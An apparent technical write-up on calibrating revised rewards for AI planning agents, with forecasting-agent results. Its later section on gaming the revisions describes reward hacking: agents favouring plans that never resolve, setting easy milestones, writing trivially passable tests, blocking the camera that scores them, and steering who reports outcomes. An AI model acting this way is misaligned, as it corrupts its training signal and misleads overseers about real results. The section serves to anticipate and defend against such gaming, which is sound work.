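The movement test is poor at detecting an inflated prior. If the true success rate is 42% instead of 55%, the expected sum rises by only about 0.008, less than half of the standard error for 100 plans. Estimates can also pass the tests without being useful. If 40% of plans succeed, a trainer who gave every plan 0.40 until month six would pass both the average and movement tests without telling good plans from bad ones. The reviewer should measure accuracy too, for example with the Brier score.

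### Calibration at each stage

Once outcomes arrive, the reviewer can check whether plans with an estimate of 0.71 succeed 71% of the time. Each stage needs its own check, because errors at different stages can cancel out in a combined check. The table shows what to expect from 100 plans with a prior of 0.55.

| Evidence so far | Plans | Estimate | Expected successes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
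| Rubric score only | 100 | 0.55 | 55 | 5.0 |
| First milestone met | 62 | 0.71 | 44 | 3.6 |
| First milestone missed | 38 | 0.29 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Both milestones met | 40 | 0.82 | 33 | 2.4 |
| First met, second missed | 22 | 0.50 | 11 | 2.3 |

If every row has fewer successes than expected, the prior is probably too high. If the first row is accurate, but plans that met milestones succeed less often than expected and plans that missed them succeed more often, the trainer is giving the milestones too much weight.

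More evidence doesn't guarantee better probabilities. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had agents forecast 330 events while a simulation replayed three months of news day by day, and the agents could revise their forecasts at any time. The best agent, GPT-5.5, finished with its top answer correct on 25% of the questions. Several models scored below zero on a version of the Brier score that gives 0 for declining to forecast. Calibrated forecasts cannot average below zero on that scale, so those models were miscalibrated. Qwen3.6 Plus, run with its standard software, became less calibrated as the simulation went on.

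The strongest check is a held-out set of plans that the trainer follows to the end and never uses to fit the prior or the milestone rates. The trainer should choose these plans at random on the day the agent writes them and pay for a final measurement even if the company abandons the plan. Each major version of the policy needs its own held-out plans, because plans from an old policy can't show whether the judge now overrates plans from the new one. Fifty held-out plans are enough to detect a large error in the prior but not a small one.

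### Milkyway's provisional lessons

*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* describes Milkyway, an agent that returns to the same question several times and compares its notes from each attempt. It uses the differences to write short lessons about which factors to track, how to handle evidence and when to stay uncertain. It can add at most two lessons after each attempt, and they may not contain a predicted answer. The lessons are provisional until the event resolves, when the system can use the outcome to keep, change or drop them.

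With GPT-5.4, Milkyway scored 60.85 on the FutureX forecasting benchmark, compared with 57.55 for the best competing agent. On 216 FutureWorld questions, it scored 69.05, compared with 66.27.

A separate test compared Milkyway with an otherwise identical agent that kept no lessons. Both made one forecast a day, starting four days before each event resolved.

| Model and number of questions | No lessons, first to last | Milkyway, first to last | Extra gain |
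|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 35 | 49.6 to 50.4 | 44.0 to 58.0 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4, 28 | 53.0 to 60.8 | 50.0 to 66.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 28 | 56.5 to 60.2 | 55.5 to 68.5 | 9.3 |
| GLM-5.1, 28 | 60.5 to 65.0 | 55.0 to 70.5 | 11.0 |

Milkyway gained more in all four comparisons, but it also started lower each time, before it had written any lessons. Its lead on the last day was therefore smaller than the difference in gains, at 5.5 to 8.3 points. The last three comparisons share the same 28 questions, the only ones of the original 50 that the researchers could score. Scores on so few questions also vary a lot. When the agent without lessons repeated its forecasts four times on a single day, its scores ranged from 32.5 to 54.4. The results are promising, but they don't establish the size of the benefit.

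The paper's main example is also weaker evidence for the lessons than it appears. On a question about migration to a Chinese province, the right answer was 4.48. Milkyway forecast 35.20, then 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24, while the agent without lessons ended at 27.18. But lessons could not affect a forecast until the third day, so they didn't cause the large improvement on the second day and at most helped Milkyway stay close to the answer.

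The researchers did not separately measure the effect of the check after resolution, or test whether checked lessons help with later questions. Milkyway is therefore evidence for learning before an outcome is known, but not for correcting those lessons afterward. Correction may matter, because Goel, Chandak and colleagues saw agents treat lessons they had written earlier as certain and then make overconfident mistakes.

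### Ways to game the revisions

A policy trained on revised rewards may learn to exploit the way the trainer revises them. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in games and small experiments, but apparently no one has published an experiment that tests for it in long-range plans with revised rewards.

| Weakness | Observed elsewhere | Inferred for plans |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing outcomes | A program paused a game just before losing | The policy favours plans that resolve slowly or never |
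| Easy milestones | A boat-racing agent collected checkpoint rewards and never finished | The policy writes milestones that almost any plan would meet |
| Weak resolution rules | A coding model wrote tests that were trivial to pass | The policy leaves success vague or easy to reach |
| Influence over reports | A simulated agent blocked the camera that scored it | The policy has results reported by people who favour the plan |

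#### Plans that never resolve

Suppose a trainer uses the raw score of 0.80 as a plan's reward until the plan resolves, and 55% of such plans succeed. Plans that resolve end up with an average reward of 0.55, while a plan that never resolves keeps its 0.80, which is 0.25 more. A plan that takes twelve months to resolve instead of six keeps the extra 0.25 for twice as long, and the policy has changed more by then, which makes the correction less accurate.

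Calibration lowers the starting reward to 0.55, so a typical plan gains nothing by staying unresolved. But some ways to gain remain:

| Situation | Average if every plan resolves | Average with missing outcomes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no plan resolves | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated prior, no plan resolves | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Prior out of date, no plan resolves | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
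| Calibrated prior, only failures stay unresolved | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

In the third row, training has inflated the scores and the true success rate has fallen to 42%. In the last row, successes earn 1 and failures keep their prior of 0.55, so the average reward is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.80. A calibrated prior doesn't prevent this, because it is right for plans in general but too high for plans whose outcomes go missing.

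In the closest observed case, according to Cracked's *Tetris*, a program playing Tetris dropped its blocks with no regard for position, then paused the game just before it would have lost. A warehouse plan could similarly avoid a recorded failure by, for example, recommending that the company change how it counts late deliveries in month five.

To remove the incentive, the trainer can follow up a random sample of unresolved plans and use the success rate in that sample as the final reward for the rest. If only failures go missing, that rate is 0 and the gain disappears. Plans that end for unrelated reasons, such as the closure of a warehouse, need a separate group so they don't receive the same penalty. The trainer should also check whether newer versions of the policy write plans with later deadlines or more missing outcomes, since the policy may be learning to avoid resolution.

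#### Easy milestones

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that concentrated on checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* states more generally that each extra reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

Suppose the agent chooses a first milestone that nearly every plan meets, so meeting it should raise the estimate only from 0.55 to 0.56. If the trainer applies the usual rates of 80% and 40%, the estimate rises to 0.71. The final outcome cancels the extra 0.15, but until then the policy trains on a reward that is too high. The reviewer could catch this at month one, because the average revision would be about +0.15 instead of zero.

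Milestones that only require an activity are also easy to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that satisfy a requirement to use a tool but ignore what the tool returns. Similarly, an agent could meet the milestone "Hold a meeting with the carrier" even if the meeting changes nothing. A milestone that requires a measured fall in late deliveries is harder to fake.

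The trainer should give each milestone only as much weight as past outcomes support. *MileGPO* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents in simulated household and shopping tasks. It looks for milestones that recur in successful attempts and adjusts the credit for each based on how strongly final rewards support it, since not every step in a successful attempt is real progress.

#### Control over rules and reports

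An agent that helps define the criteria for its own success can make them easier to meet. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for making the tests correct, but not for making them thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its training reward rose, but its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests.

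In another of their experiments, a simple agent in a simulated grid had to move one block to a goal, watched by a camera that would end the task. The agent learned to block the camera and score twice. An agent planning for a warehouse could do the equivalent by choosing who reports late deliveries or which orders count. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a related danger, which is that an agent that judges its own progress can learn to produce favourable verdicts without improving its real results.

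Farquhar and colleagues prevented both behaviours by training each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later. This judgement did not depend on actual outcomes. When they let it depend on outcomes, agents could again learn to set up a false success over several steps.

This is a real objection to revising rewards, since the purpose of a revision is to bring in outcomes. The alternative is to train only on an overseer's judgement, but the agent can still write plans that merely please the overseer, and it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise.

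A trainer who does use outcomes can limit the agent's influence over them by having someone else write the resolution rule, choose the milestones and collect the results. The risk is greatest if the agent that wrote the plan also advises the company during those six months or drafts its progress reports, because it can then affect both the result and the evidence used to judge it.
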